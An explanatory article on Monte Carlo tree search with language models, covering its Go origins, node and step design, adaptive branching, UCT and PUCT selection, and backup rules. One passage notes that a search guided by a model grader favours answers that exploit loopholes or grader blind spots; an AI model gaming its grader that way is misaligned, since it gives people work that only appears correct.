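# Monte Carlo tree search with language models: reasoning, agents and loopholes

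## What Monte Carlo tree search is and how language models came to use it

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for finding a good sequence of decisions when there are too many sequences to try them all. It builds a tree of the options tried so far and records how well each one turned out. Most further tries go to the branches with the best results, and some go to branches that have hardly been explored. Methods that estimate something by random sampling are usually called "Monte Carlo" methods, after the casino. Computer scientists devised MCTS in 2006 for programs that play the board game Go, and it became famous ten years later through AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the full-sized game. More recently, researchers have used language models within MCTS. The model proposes options, such as the next line of a proof, an edit to a program or a click on a web page,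 and the search determines which ones to explore further.

A language model suits this because its answers vary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set. The probability of a whole answer x is therefore a product, in which each token depends on all the tokens before it:

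p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Two runs on the same prompt may part at the third word and end in different answers.

How much repeated runs differ depends on a setting called temperature. Before each draw, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. If two continuations have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 into 67% and 33%. Close to zero, the most likely token comes up almost every time, so repeated runs are nearly identical and ten tries are about as useful as one. At high temperatures, unlikely tokens come up so often that the text stops making sense, so a search needs a temperature in between.

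### A small puzzle as a tree

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and must use each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test searches with language models, and *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) still used it as the worked example. One instance in *Tree of Thoughts* is 4, 9, 10, 13.

Each node of the tree is a partial solution, here the set of numbers still to be combined. The starting node, or root, is 4, 9, 10, 13. Each step replaces two numbers with the result of combining them, so 13 − 9 = 4 leads to the node 4, 4, 10. From there 10 − 4 = 6 leads to 4, 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the puzzle. There are 36 possible first steps (six pairs, and six ways to combine each, since order matters in subtraction and division), then 18, then 6, which makes 3,888 complete paths. *Algorithm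 of Thoughts* (2023) gives a larger figure, nearly 13,000 distinct expressions, from what it calls a cursory calculation. A computer can try all of them in an instant in either case, so the puzzle doesn't require a clever search, but it is a useful example because a reader can check everything by hand.

A wrong first step can make the puzzle unsolvable. For example, 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24. Yao and colleagues found that when GPT-4 reasoned straight through to an answer, around 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

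To discover that 4, 4, 10 is a better position than 10, 13, 13, a program needs a scorer, which grades a node or a finished solution. Arithmetic is enough to score finished solutions. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023), which ran MCTS on this puzzle, gave +1 to a final equation that equals 24 and uses every number once, and −1 to anything else. That rule can't grade a half-finished node, so the program performs a rollout, in which it continues from the node to a finished result and scores that. One rollout from 4, 4, 10 might go 4 + 4 = 8, then 8 + 10 = 18, and score −1. Another might go 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24, and score +1. The node's value, the running estimate of how good it is, would then be the average of the two scores, 0. Every rollout from 10, 13, 13 scores −1, so that node's value never rises.

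The number of rollouts this takes depends on how the program picks the steps in each one. Only 2 of the 108 ways to finish from 4, 4, 10 reach 24, so a program that picked steps at random would need dozens of rollouts to distinguish this node from one that cannot reach 24. A language model that can do some arithmetic should propose 10 − 4 = 6 far more often than random selection would, and this is a large part of what it contributes.

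One round of MCTS has four phases. In selection, the program walks down from the root until it reaches a node it has not yet expanded. At each node on the way, it takes the branch with the best combination of high value and few visits, usually calculated with the UCT or PUCT formula. In expansion, it adds one or more new steps below the node it reached. In evaluation, it estimates how good the new node is, by a rollout or by a direct estimate from a model. In backup, it uses the result to update the value and visit count of every node on the path back to the root. Many papers call evaluation by rollout "simulation" and backup "back-propagation". The rounds repeat until the search budget, set in rounds, tokens or dollars, runs out.

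### Neighbouring methods

People use several simpler procedures with language models, and papers do not always keep them apart from MCTS.

A chain of thought is a single path in which the model writes out intermediate steps and ends with an answer. If the first step was 4 + 9, the rest is wasted. Best-of-n draws n such paths independently and keeps the one with the highest score. In the *Tree of Thoughts* experiments, single chains of thought solved 4% of the puzzles, but for 49% of the puzzles at least one of 100 chains was right. Nothing carries over between attempts, so the hundredth is as likely to open with 4 + 9 as the first.

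Beam search extends several partial solutions one level at a time, keeping the b best after each level and discarding the rest. This works well if the scorer can judge unfinished work, but the search cannot return to a good partial solution that it discarded because of a poor early score.

Best-first search keeps every open node in a queue and always extends the one with the highest score, so it can return to a branch it left earlier. A*, the best-known variety, ranks nodes by the cost of reaching them plus an estimate of the remaining cost. In its ordinary form, A* makes this estimate once, when the node enters the queue. MCTS keeps updating its values as each new result changes the values of all the nodes above it, and the bonus for few visits brings the search back to nodes that scored poorly at first. This matters mostly when scores are noisy, because if one rollout scores a node too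 high, lower results from later rollouts will bring its value back down.

MCTS is still closely related to best-first search. Baier's *Research Summary* describes it as best-first tree search combined with Monte Carlo evaluation. Without the rollouts and the bonus for rarely visited nodes, it is close to plain best-first search.

### From Go to language models

Coulom's 2006 paper, *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, addressed the difficulty of evaluating positions in Go. Chess programs stop their search at a quiet position and use a formula to estimate who stands better. Go positions are seldom quiet, and nobody had a good formula for them. The alternative was to play many random games from a position to the end and average the results. Earlier programs had already combined random games with a tree, but they permanently discarded moves that looked weak,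 and some of those moves were good. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, stored at each node the number of games that had passed through it and the sum of their results. It shifted later games towards the better moves but never let the probability of any move fall to zero.

Crazy Stone won a computer tournament on the small 9 × 9 board, but Coulom put the victory down largely to luck, since there were only six rounds. His longer matches against GNU Go, a conventional program, are more informative. Crazy Stone won 25% of games when it had four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. It was still the weaker player, but it improved with more computing time.

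The same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári supplied the theory in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated the choice at each node like that of a gambler dividing his coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and the machines he knows little about. They proved that with their rule, UCT, the probability that the search recommends a wrong first move shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the task has a fixed maximum length and a fixed number of options at each point. This is a long-run guarantee, so it doesn't ensure that a search of fifty rounds will recommend a good move.

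Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value network, which predicts the winner from the position on the board. The policy network lets the search concentrate on a few plausible moves, and the value network lets it evaluate a position without playing the game to the end. AlphaGo still used rollouts, and averaged their results with the value network's predictions. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Its successor AlphaZero, described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, relied on the network's estimate alone, so by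 2017 the most successful "Monte Carlo" tree search no longer played random games to the end. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, as good proposals made up for the much smaller number of tries.

A language model can fill both roles, proposing plausible next steps and judging progress, without any training for the particular task. Three systems from 2023 took this approach. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 proposed steps for the Game of 24 and rated each resulting node three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the five best nodes at each level. This is beam search, since the program doesn't count visits or pass results back up the tree as MCTS would. Yao and colleagues explicitly leave MCTS for future work, although later writers often cite their paper as if it had used it. The system solved 74%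 of a hundred fairly difficult puzzles, against 4% for single chains of thought. These results are from the GPT-4 of May 2023, and a gap that large is unlikely with a current model.

Reasoning via Planning (RAP), from the same month, did use MCTS. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used one prompt to have a model propose an action and another to have the same model predict the resulting state. In Blocksworld, a test that involves restacking blocks into a given arrangement, the model would propose picking up the orange block and then describe where all the blocks were afterwards. RAP uses all four phases of MCTS, with UCT for selection. With LLaMA-33B, a fairly small open model, it solved an average of 64% of problems that needed two, four or six moves, while chain of thought solved almost none. Hao and colleagues cite an earlier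 system, CoRe (2022), that used MCTS to solve math word problems.

A predicted state may be wrong. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in late 2023) introduced Language Agent Tree Search, which replaces the predicted state with an observed one. The model acts as an agent, issuing a command to a web page or running code, and the node stores the actual result.

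Much of the later work is called "tree search" but uses only some of these parts. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that have altered every phase. In some, a node is a complete answer and each step rewrites it, so the tree no longer follows a solution from beginning to end. Others pass the maximum value up the tree instead of the average. Another survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), classes RAP as conventional, with standard expansion and backup. A reader who wants to know what a given system does can check its description for whether a result changes the values of the nodes above it and whether the choice of the next branch depends on visit counts. A system with neither feature is a beam search or a best-first search, which may be adequate for the job, but evidence about MCTS does not carry over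 to it.

### What changes when the moves are text

The rules of Go determine the legal moves, about 250 in a typical position, but there is no list of possible next sentences for a proof. The program has to get a handful of candidates from the model and build the tree from those. If the right idea is not among them, the search cannot find it, however well it selects. The guarantee of Kocsis and Szepesvári covers only the options in the tree. The Game of 24 is a misleading example because it has only 36 possible openings, few enough to list.

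Rollouts also take far more computation with language models. AlphaGo's fast rollout policy picked a move in two millionths of a second, so it could choose all the moves of a game in less than a millisecond. Pachi, one of the Go programs it played against, ran 100,000 simulations for every move. If a language model needed five seconds for a rollout, 100,000 in a row would take almost six days. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the Tree of Thoughts search at about 70 nodes per puzzle with four model calls each, or about 280 calls to combine four small numbers. Hao and colleagues reduced the computation by leaving the more demanding parts of their scoring out of the rollouts. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 rollouts as the typical range. With so few rollouts, the averages are rough, and the results depend heavily on the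 quality of the model's proposals and of the scorer.

One thing is easier with text. To return to an earlier node, the program only has to feed the model the text up to that point, as Zhou and colleagues note. (An agent that has sent an email cannot go back so cheaply.)

The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, and arithmetic shows whether an answer in the Game of 24 equals 24, but many of the tasks people give to language models have no such test. When Yao and colleagues applied Tree of Thoughts to short pieces of creative writing, there was no correct answer to compare with, so they had GPT-4 grade each passage for coherence from 1 to 10. They also compared pairs of passages themselves, without knowing which method had produced which. A model's grades can be wrong, and a search guided by them will favour whatever scores highly, including answers that exploit a loophole in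 the task or a blind spot in the grader.

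## Setting up the tree: what counts as a node and how steps are generated

The designer of a search must first decide what each node contains and how much work each step does. A program searching for a proof could branch after every line or only after each complete proof. This choice determines what the scorer evaluates and how large the tree becomes.

### Three kinds of node

For mathematics, a node usually holds the problem and every reasoning step so far. The technical report *MCTS-Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that stores these as a single piece of text. To take a step, the program sends the text to the model, asks for the next step and appends the reply. The reasoning ends when the model writes "ANSWER:" and a result.

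A node can instead hold a complete solution, with each step revising its parent's solution. This suits code, including programs for scientific problems, because the search can run tests on every node. Wei and colleagues also describe nodes that pair the current state with a single action. For example, a node in RAP, the system that restacked blocks, holds an arrangement of blocks and one move.

The equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, whose solution is x = 7, shows how much the choice matters. With partial lines of reasoning as nodes, part of the tree might look like this:

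```
3(x − 2) = x + 8
├─ 3x − 6 = x + 8
│  ├─ 2x − 6 = 8 ── 2x = 14 ── x = 7
│  └─ 3x = x + 2 ── 2x = 2 ── x = 1
└─ 3x − 2 = x + 8 ── 2x = 10 ── x = 5
```

The model has made two typical mistakes. In the bottom branch it forgot to multiply the 2 by 3, and in the middle one it subtracted 6 from the right-hand side when it should have added it. With complete solutions as nodes, the same attempts would give a different tree:

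```
3(x − 2) = x + 8
├─ full solution, x = 5 (left side 9, right side 13)
│  └─ revised solution, x = 7 (left side 15, right side 15)
└─ full solution, x = 1 (left side −3, right side 9)
```

When nodes are partial lines of reasoning, the search can easily reuse good work. Once 3x − 6 = x + 8 is in the tree, later attempts can start from it, so the model doesn't have to get the first line right again. But scoring this node takes a rollout or a trained reward model. Mistakes also carry forward. Everything below 3x − 2 = x + 8 starts from a false equation, so every answer there will be wrong unless the model notices the error. The text also grows with each step, which *MCTS-Reasoning* lists as a limitation, though its software can optionally compress long reasoning.

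If each node is a complete solution, the program can substitute its answer into the equation immediately, so it needs no rollouts. It can also include the result in the next prompt, for example that x = 5 gives 9 on the left and 13 on the right. But the model has to write a whole solution for every node, which takes little compute for four lines of algebra and a lot for a program of several hundred lines. The check also doesn't show which line is wrong, so a revision may change a correct line and keep the mistake.

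For example, the state might be the equation "3x − 6 = x + 8" and the action "subtract x from both sides". The scorer can judge that step from this short input because the rest of the solution depends only on the current equation. In a word problem, such a short input may not be enough, since a step may rely on a quantity that the model defined ten lines earlier. For reasoning with tools, *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines the state as the whole history of the interaction. A step is then a stretch of reasoning, a tool call or a final answer, and the tool's output becomes part of the next state.

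### How long a step should be

A step might be one sentence, one equation or one inference, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and the program needs a way to tell where it ends. It can stop the model at a line break, which works for code and neatly formatted algebra, or prompt the model for a single step. When the model uses tools, the obvious place to end a step is after each call, because the software has to pause there anyway to run the tool. Some systems end a step after a fixed number of tokens, which is simple but can split an equation.

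Another option is to branch where the model is uncertain. The entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly they are spread. Two continuations at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits. After "2x = 14, so x =" almost all the probability should be on 7, so drawing four candidates there would be wasteful.

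But high entropy can also come from differences in wording. "Subtract x from both sides" and "take x away from each side" begin with different tokens and lead to the same equation. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) therefore uses semantic entropy, which treats continuations with the same meaning as one, and branches where it is highest. The paper argues that branching at random, at fixed lengths or at high token entropy doesn't produce enough variety. Its search generates attempts for training a model, so the result may not hold for a search that answers a single question.

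Shorter steps make the tree much larger. If a solution takes 8 steps and the program draws 4 candidates at each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 complete paths. Generating the whole tree would take 87,380 model calls, one for each node below the root. Dividing the same solution into 16 smaller steps raises the number of paths to more than 4 billion, while using 4 larger steps reduces it to 256.

Wei and colleagues give 8 to 20 steps as the typical depth for mathematics, so eight is at the low end. A search of 128 rollouts, the most in their range, would complete at most 0.2% of the 65,536 paths. If it added one node per rollout and spread the nodes evenly, it would fill the first three levels of the tree and a small part of the fourth.

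Longer steps shrink the tree but give the scorer fewer chances to catch a mistake, and the search may have to discard a whole ten-line step because of one bad line. A reasonable starting point is the smallest piece of work that a scorer could mark as right or wrong, which in the algebra problem is one new equation.

### Getting candidates that differ

The easiest way to get several candidates is to send the model the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero. Wei and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as typical for code, but a good setting for one model may not suit another. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) first ran GPT-4o at 0.6 and DeepSeek-V3 at 1.5 on the same programming problems. They later lowered DeepSeek-V3 to 1.0, following its documentation.

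Raising the temperature often changes the wording of a step before it changes the idea. One remedy, which Yao and colleagues used for the Game of 24, is to ask for several different next steps in a single reply, so that the model writes each suggestion with the earlier ones in its context.

Another way is to vary the instructions. *MILES* (2026) keeps a memory of instructions for individual steps, selects those that seem to fit the reasoning so far and has the model write the next step under each. For an equation, one instruction might be to expand the brackets and another to divide both sides by a common factor. *MILES* does not use MCTS for its search, on the grounds that selection and backup may steer the search towards wrong answers when the model is uncertain.

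The number of candidates at each node matters too. If the model proposes a necessary step 10% of the time, four draws will all miss it 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Twenty draws reduce this to 12%, but twenty children at every node would create 25.6 billion paths over 8 steps. It makes more sense to give some nodes many children and others few.

### Adding a child or going deeper

Whenever the search reaches a node, the program can add another child there or move on to an existing one. If nodes are complete solutions, this is a choice between making a new attempt and working more on an old one. Best-of-n, or repeated sampling, only makes new attempts, while sequential refinement keeps revising a single solution. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* points out that refinement may never recover from a misguided first attempt, and that repeated sampling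 never improves an attempt that was nearly right.

Many MCTS systems set the number of children in advance. Progressive widening, which Coulom introduced for Go in 2007, increases it as the node receives more visits. In the usual form, a node with N visits may have at most

k = ⌈C · N^α⌉

children, where the brackets mean rounding up, C is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, a node may have a second child at its second visit, a third at its fifth, a fourth at its tenth and a tenth at its 82nd. The early children get a fair trial before new ones join them, and the nodes that the search visits most get the most candidates. A higher α adds children faster. At α = 1, still with C = 1, every visit to the root allows another child, and a program that always adds one is simply doing repeated sampling.

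The formula uses only visit counts, so two nodes with the same number of visits get new children at the same rate, even if one node's children all score 0.9 and the other's all score 0.1. A new child is probably more useful at the node whose children score 0.1.

Misaki and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI designed adaptive branching MCTS (AB-MCTS) to use the scores as well. Its nodes are complete solutions. Besides its existing children, each node has a placeholder for generating a new one. The program keeps probability distributions for the placeholder and the existing children over the score that the next solution from there would get. It draws one random score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw, a method known as Thompson sampling.

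If the highest draw belongs to an existing child, the program moves down to that child and chooses again. If it belongs to the placeholder, the model writes a new solution at that point. This is a fresh attempt at the root and a revision anywhere below it, where the prompt includes the earlier solutions on the path and their feedback. The program then uses the new solution's score to update the distributions on the way back up the tree.

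One variant describes the scores with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters. Both parameters start at 0.5, and each score r adds r to the first and 1 − r to the second. After scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the parameters are 1.9 and 1.1, which gives a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.24. After twenty scores averaging 0.7, the mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Draws for the branch with two scores vary more, so they will often be higher than draws for the other branch despite the lower mean. The search therefore still explores little-visited branches without the separate bonus in UCT.

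The harder problem is to predict the score of a solution that doesn't exist yet. Another variant, AB-MCTS-M, estimates it from the other children of the node. It assumes that each child j has its own underlying quality αⱼ and that these qualities come from a common distribution:

score = αⱼ + σ_y · ε, with αⱼ = μ + σ_α · εⱼ

Here μ is the average quality, σ_α measures how much the children differ from one another, σ_y measures how much scores vary within one branch, and ε and εⱼ are random noise. A new child is one more draw from the same distribution, so it has a fair chance of beating all the existing children if they differ widely, but will probably be poor if they are all about equally poor.

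### How well adaptive branching works

Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling, sequential refinement and a standard MCTS that adds five children at each expansion. LiveCodeBench and CodeContest are sets of competitive programming problems. The search could use the results of the public tests, but a solution counted as correct only if it passed all the hidden ones. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model had to write this rule as a program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with GPT-4o and a budget of 128 model calls. "Gaussian" and "Beta" are two versions of a simpler variant, AB-MCTS-A.

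| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 37.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
| Standard MCTS | 36.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| AB-MCTS-M | 38.9 | 40.6 | 12.3 |
| AB-MCTS-A (Gaussian) | 39.1 | 40.2 | 13.0 |
| AB-MCTS-A (Beta) | 38.7 | 40.4 | 14.0 |

On the programming problems, AB-MCTS scored one to three percentage points higher than repeated sampling. Repeated sampling did best on ARC-AGI, and did so again with DeepSeek-V3, scoring 18.6% against 18.3% for the best version of AB-MCTS. Standard MCTS led on LiveCodeBench with DeepSeek-V3, 43.2% to 43.0%.

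These differences are small, given that the team repeated the experiments three to five times and the ARC-AGI set has only 100 problems. An early abstract of *Wider or Deeper?* said that AB-MCTS "consistently outperforms" repeated sampling and standard MCTS, but the abstract published at NeurIPS omits the word "consistently".

The better argument for AB-MCTS is that it rarely does badly. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, AB-MCTS-M had an average rank of 2.3, against 3.5 for repeated sampling and 4.2 for standard MCTS. The team also tried three machine learning competitions from MLE-Bench, where each candidate solution could use a high-end graphics processor for up to an hour. Among the three simpler methods, a different one did best in each competition. AB-MCTS-M came first or equal first in two and a close second in the other, though with only one run of each. That makes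 it a sensible default when you don't know whether fresh attempts or revisions will work better on a task.

A search can also get variety from using several models, since they tend to make different mistakes. In a further experiment, each node had one placeholder per model, so the same sampling procedure also chose which model would write the next solution. The experiment used 120 problems from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, with 250 model calls for each. Repeated sampling with OpenAI's o4-mini found at least one correct program for 23% of the problems, and AB-MCTS with the same model did so for 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the figure to just over 30%.

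On one puzzle that none of the three models had solved alone, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, and the other two models used it as a starting point to reach a correct one. The team didn't try repeated sampling with all three models, so it isn't clear how much of the last gain came from the tree and how much from having more models. The percentages also measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. When the team used a simple rule to pick two final answers, the system with three models solved only 19.2%.

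### Signs of a bad setup

Printing the children of a few nodes before running a large search makes it easy to spot the most common fault, which is that the children are nearly identical. Four children of the root might read "expand the bracket", "multiply out", "distribute the 3" and "remove the parentheses", all followed by 3x − 6 = x + 8. The program has then generated the same step four times, and the duplicates will divide the visits that the step would otherwise have received. A program can merge children that lead to the same equation. If few remain after merging, the search needs a higher temperature, more varied prompts or a second model.

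Steps that are too small to score are harder to spot. A step like "Now consider the right-hand side" is neither right nor wrong, so its score is mostly noise. One way to test for this is to score the same node several times and compare the spread with the differences between its siblings' scores. If the two are about the same, the scores don't distinguish the siblings, and joining two or three steps into one may help.

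If the model never proposes a correct step, the search still runs but returns wrong answers, often wrong in the same way, however large the budget. To test for this, one can take a problem with a known solution, draw fifty candidates at the node where the search goes wrong, and count how many contain the right step. If none do, the model probably proposes it less than 6% of the time, and a search with four children per node will usually miss it. If the search can finish once the correct step is added by hand, the fault lies in how the program generates candidates.

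A missing end marker can cause a correct solution to be recorded as a failure. *MCTS-Reasoning* specifies that a rollout scores zero if it reaches its depth limit without an "ANSWER:" line. If the model solves an equation but ends with "so x is 7", the program will keep asking for steps until it reaches the limit, then give the solution a zero.

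## Running the search: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup

Once the model can propose usable steps, the four phases of MCTS form a short loop. When each node holds the reasoning so far, the loop goes like this:

1. Create the root from the problem statement, with a visit count of zero and a total score of zero.
2. Selection: start at the root. As long as the current node has its full number of children, work out the UCT or PUCT score of each child and move to the child with the highest.
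3. Expansion: ask the model for one next step and add it as a new child. Skip this if the node already holds a finished solution.
4. Evaluation: let the model continue from the new node until it finishes or reaches a depth limit, and have the scorer grade the result. A program with a suitable reward model can grade the new node directly.
5. Backup: return to the root along the same path. At every node on the way, add 1 to the visit count and add the score to the total. The node's value is its total divided by its visits.
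6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then choose an answer.

This is close to the procedure in *MCTS-Reasoning*. Older game programs threw away the moves of a rollout and kept only the result, but *MCTS-Reasoning* stores every step as a node, so a later round can branch off from any step without generating the text again. If a solution takes eight steps, 50 rounds need at most 400 calls to the model and 50 to the scorer. The arithmetic for selection and backup takes almost no time by comparison.

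### Choosing the next branch

UCT gives each child the score

Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the child's value, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the user sets. Q is high for children that have done well. The second term is the exploration bonus, which shrinks with every visit to the child and grows slowly while the visits go to its siblings. A child with no visits would have an infinite bonus, so the program tries every child once before it compares them.

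PUCT changes the bonus:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the prior, the probability that the model gave the step before the search began. A step with a low prior gets a small bonus. Because of the 1 in the denominator, the formula also works for a child with no visits, so the program may never try some children. The formula still needs a provisional value for an untried child, such as 0 or the parent's value.

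Suppose a parent has had 10 visits, and each rollout scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first child succeeded in 3 of 6 rollouts, the second in 1 of 3, and the third failed in its only one. With c = 1, the scores are:

| Child | Visits | Value | Prior | UCT | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.50 + 0.62 = 1.12 | 0.50 + 0.27 = 0.77 |
| Second | 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21 | 0.33 + 0.24 = 0.57 |
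| Third | 1 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.00 + 1.52 = 1.52 | 0.00 + 0.16 = 0.16 |

A program using UCT selects the third child, since one failure is little evidence about it, while a program using PUCT selects the first. If the values stayed as they are, the PUCT program wouldn't return to the third child until the parent had about 125 visits, and most searches on mathematics problems would end before then.

PUCT therefore depends heavily on the prior. If the model gives the right step a low prior, a short search may barely explore it. One safeguard is to mix the prior with an equal share for every child. A game-playing search in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the prior a weight of 85% and the equal share a weight of 15%. In the example, this would raise the third child's prior from 0.1 to 0.135 and its bonus from 0.16 to 0.21.

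Text also makes the prior harder to calculate. AlphaGo's policy network gave one probability for each move, but a step of text has many tokens, and multiplying their probabilities penalises long steps. Twenty tokens at 90% each come to 12%, and forty come to 1.5%. A fairer measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, rescaled so that the siblings' priors add up to 1. If the program samples its candidates from the model, there is also some double counting, because likely steps are more likely to enter the tree and PUCT then favours them again.

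PUCT works best when each node has many candidates and the budget is a few dozen rounds, because UCT would use much of that budget trying each candidate once. UCT is the better choice if the prior is unreliable or the model's provider doesn't release token probabilities.

One could also show the model the tree and let it decide where to search next. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hidden binary trees six levels deep, with rewards at eight of the leaves. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did about as well as a program that picked unvisited nodes at random, and it did worse in reasoning mode. Training the model on records of searches helped. Larger models may choose better, but selection formulas take very little compute and their behaviour is easy to check.

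### Setting c

The constant c has to fit the scale of the scores. In the example, a program using UCT with any c below about 0.56 would choose the first child instead of the third. If the scorer graded from 0 to 100, the first child would have a value of 50 and a bonus of 0.62, and the program would hardly explore. The easiest fix is to rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

For that scale, the theory behind UCT suggests c = √2, or about 1.41, which is the default in *MCTS-Reasoning*. The experiments in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* used 2. For PUCT, Wei and colleagues give 1 to 4 as typical in mathematics and recommend high values for agents. The two formulas have different bonuses, so a good value of c for one doesn't indicate a good value for the other. In the example, PUCT would choose the first child whatever the value of c, because that child has both the highest value and the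 largest bonus.

These defaults assume that the scores use the whole range, but some reward models put nearly every node between 0.70 and 0.75. A bonus of around 1 then outweighs the differences between siblings, and the search divides its visits almost evenly. Rescaling the scores so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest 1 may help, as may lowering c. If the root's children all have about the same number of visits after a long run, c is probably too high, and if one child took nearly all the visits from the start while the others had one each, it is probably too low.

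### Passing scores back up the tree

Suppose the program follows UCT to the third child, and this time the rollout scores 1. With average backup, the child now has one success in two visits, so its value rises from 0 to 0.5. The parent has five successes in eleven visits, and its value rises from 0.40 to 0.45. A program can also update the value directly:

new value = old value + (score − old value) / n

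where n already includes the new visit. For the third child this is 0 + (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. As *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) points out, this is an ordinary sample average, and the word "backup" only describes the route that the score takes through the tree. In the next round the third child's UCT score is 1.59, against 1.23 and 1.13 for its siblings, so the program visits it again.

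With maximum backup, a node keeps the best score found anywhere beneath it, so the third child's value rises to 1. The other two children already have a value of 1 because each has at least one success, so the values no longer distinguish the three. Maximum backup is therefore more useful with graded scores, such as the share of tests a program passes. With an exact pass-or-fail verifier, the problem hardly arises because the search can stop at the first pass.

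A node's average score estimates how often its continuations succeed, while its maximum is the best score found so far. The two differ widely when a good position has few good continuations. In the Game of 24, only 2 of the 108 ways to finish from 4, 4, 10 succeed. If success scores +1, failure scores −1 and steps are chosen at random, the average there would settle at −0.96, close to the −1 of a dead end. The maximum would rise to +1 at the first success. The average eventually rises too, because the search visits the better children more and more often, but a short search may end before that happens.

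When a node's value is the highest score found beneath it, an overestimate by the scorer stays in that value until a higher score replaces it. Suppose every solution beneath a node has a true value of 0.5 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 10 scores will then average about 0.65, and the best of 100 about 0.75. More visits therefore tend to raise a branch's value, which attracts still more visits. The mean of the same scores stays close to 0.5.

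Wei and colleagues recommend averages for mathematics, where the scores usually come from a trained reward model, and maxima for code, where running the tests gives a reliable result. For questions that the model answers from retrieved documents, they list the minimum, because one unsupported step can ruin the whole answer. For agents, they suggest taking the maximum of the children's averages. In the example before the update, this would give the parent 0.50 instead of 0.40, and a single lucky rollout would inflate the parent's value less than under a plain maximum.

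Another compromise is the power mean, which *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

V = (Σ (nᵢ / N) · Qᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here nᵢ and Qᵢ are the visit count and value of child i, N is the sum of the visit counts, and p is at least 1. The formula gives the average when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. For the three children before the update, it gives 0.40 at p = 1, 0.43 at p = 2 and 0.48 at p = 10. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) shows that the convergence results for UCT also hold for this rule. The scores must not be negative, so a program that uses −1 for failure has to rescale them first.

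When nodes hold complete solutions, each node has its own score as well as those of its revisions. MCTSr, one such system that Wei and colleagues describe, combines a node's current value with that of its best child, so a mediocre solution that led to a good revision gains value without taking on the revision's full score.

### What the convergence guarantee assumes

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved UCT's long-run guarantee for tasks with at most D steps and K possible actions at each point. The guarantee assumes average backup and a reward between 0 and 1 for each step. It also requires multiplying the bonus by D, because the rewards along a path can add up to as much as D.

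For the choice at a single node, the proof's bound on the probability of error shrinks in proportion to

(1/t)^((ρ/2) · (Δ/36)²)

where t is the number of rounds, Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best, and ρ is a positive constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With a gap of 0.1 and ρ = 1, a million times as many rounds would lower the bound by about 0.005%.

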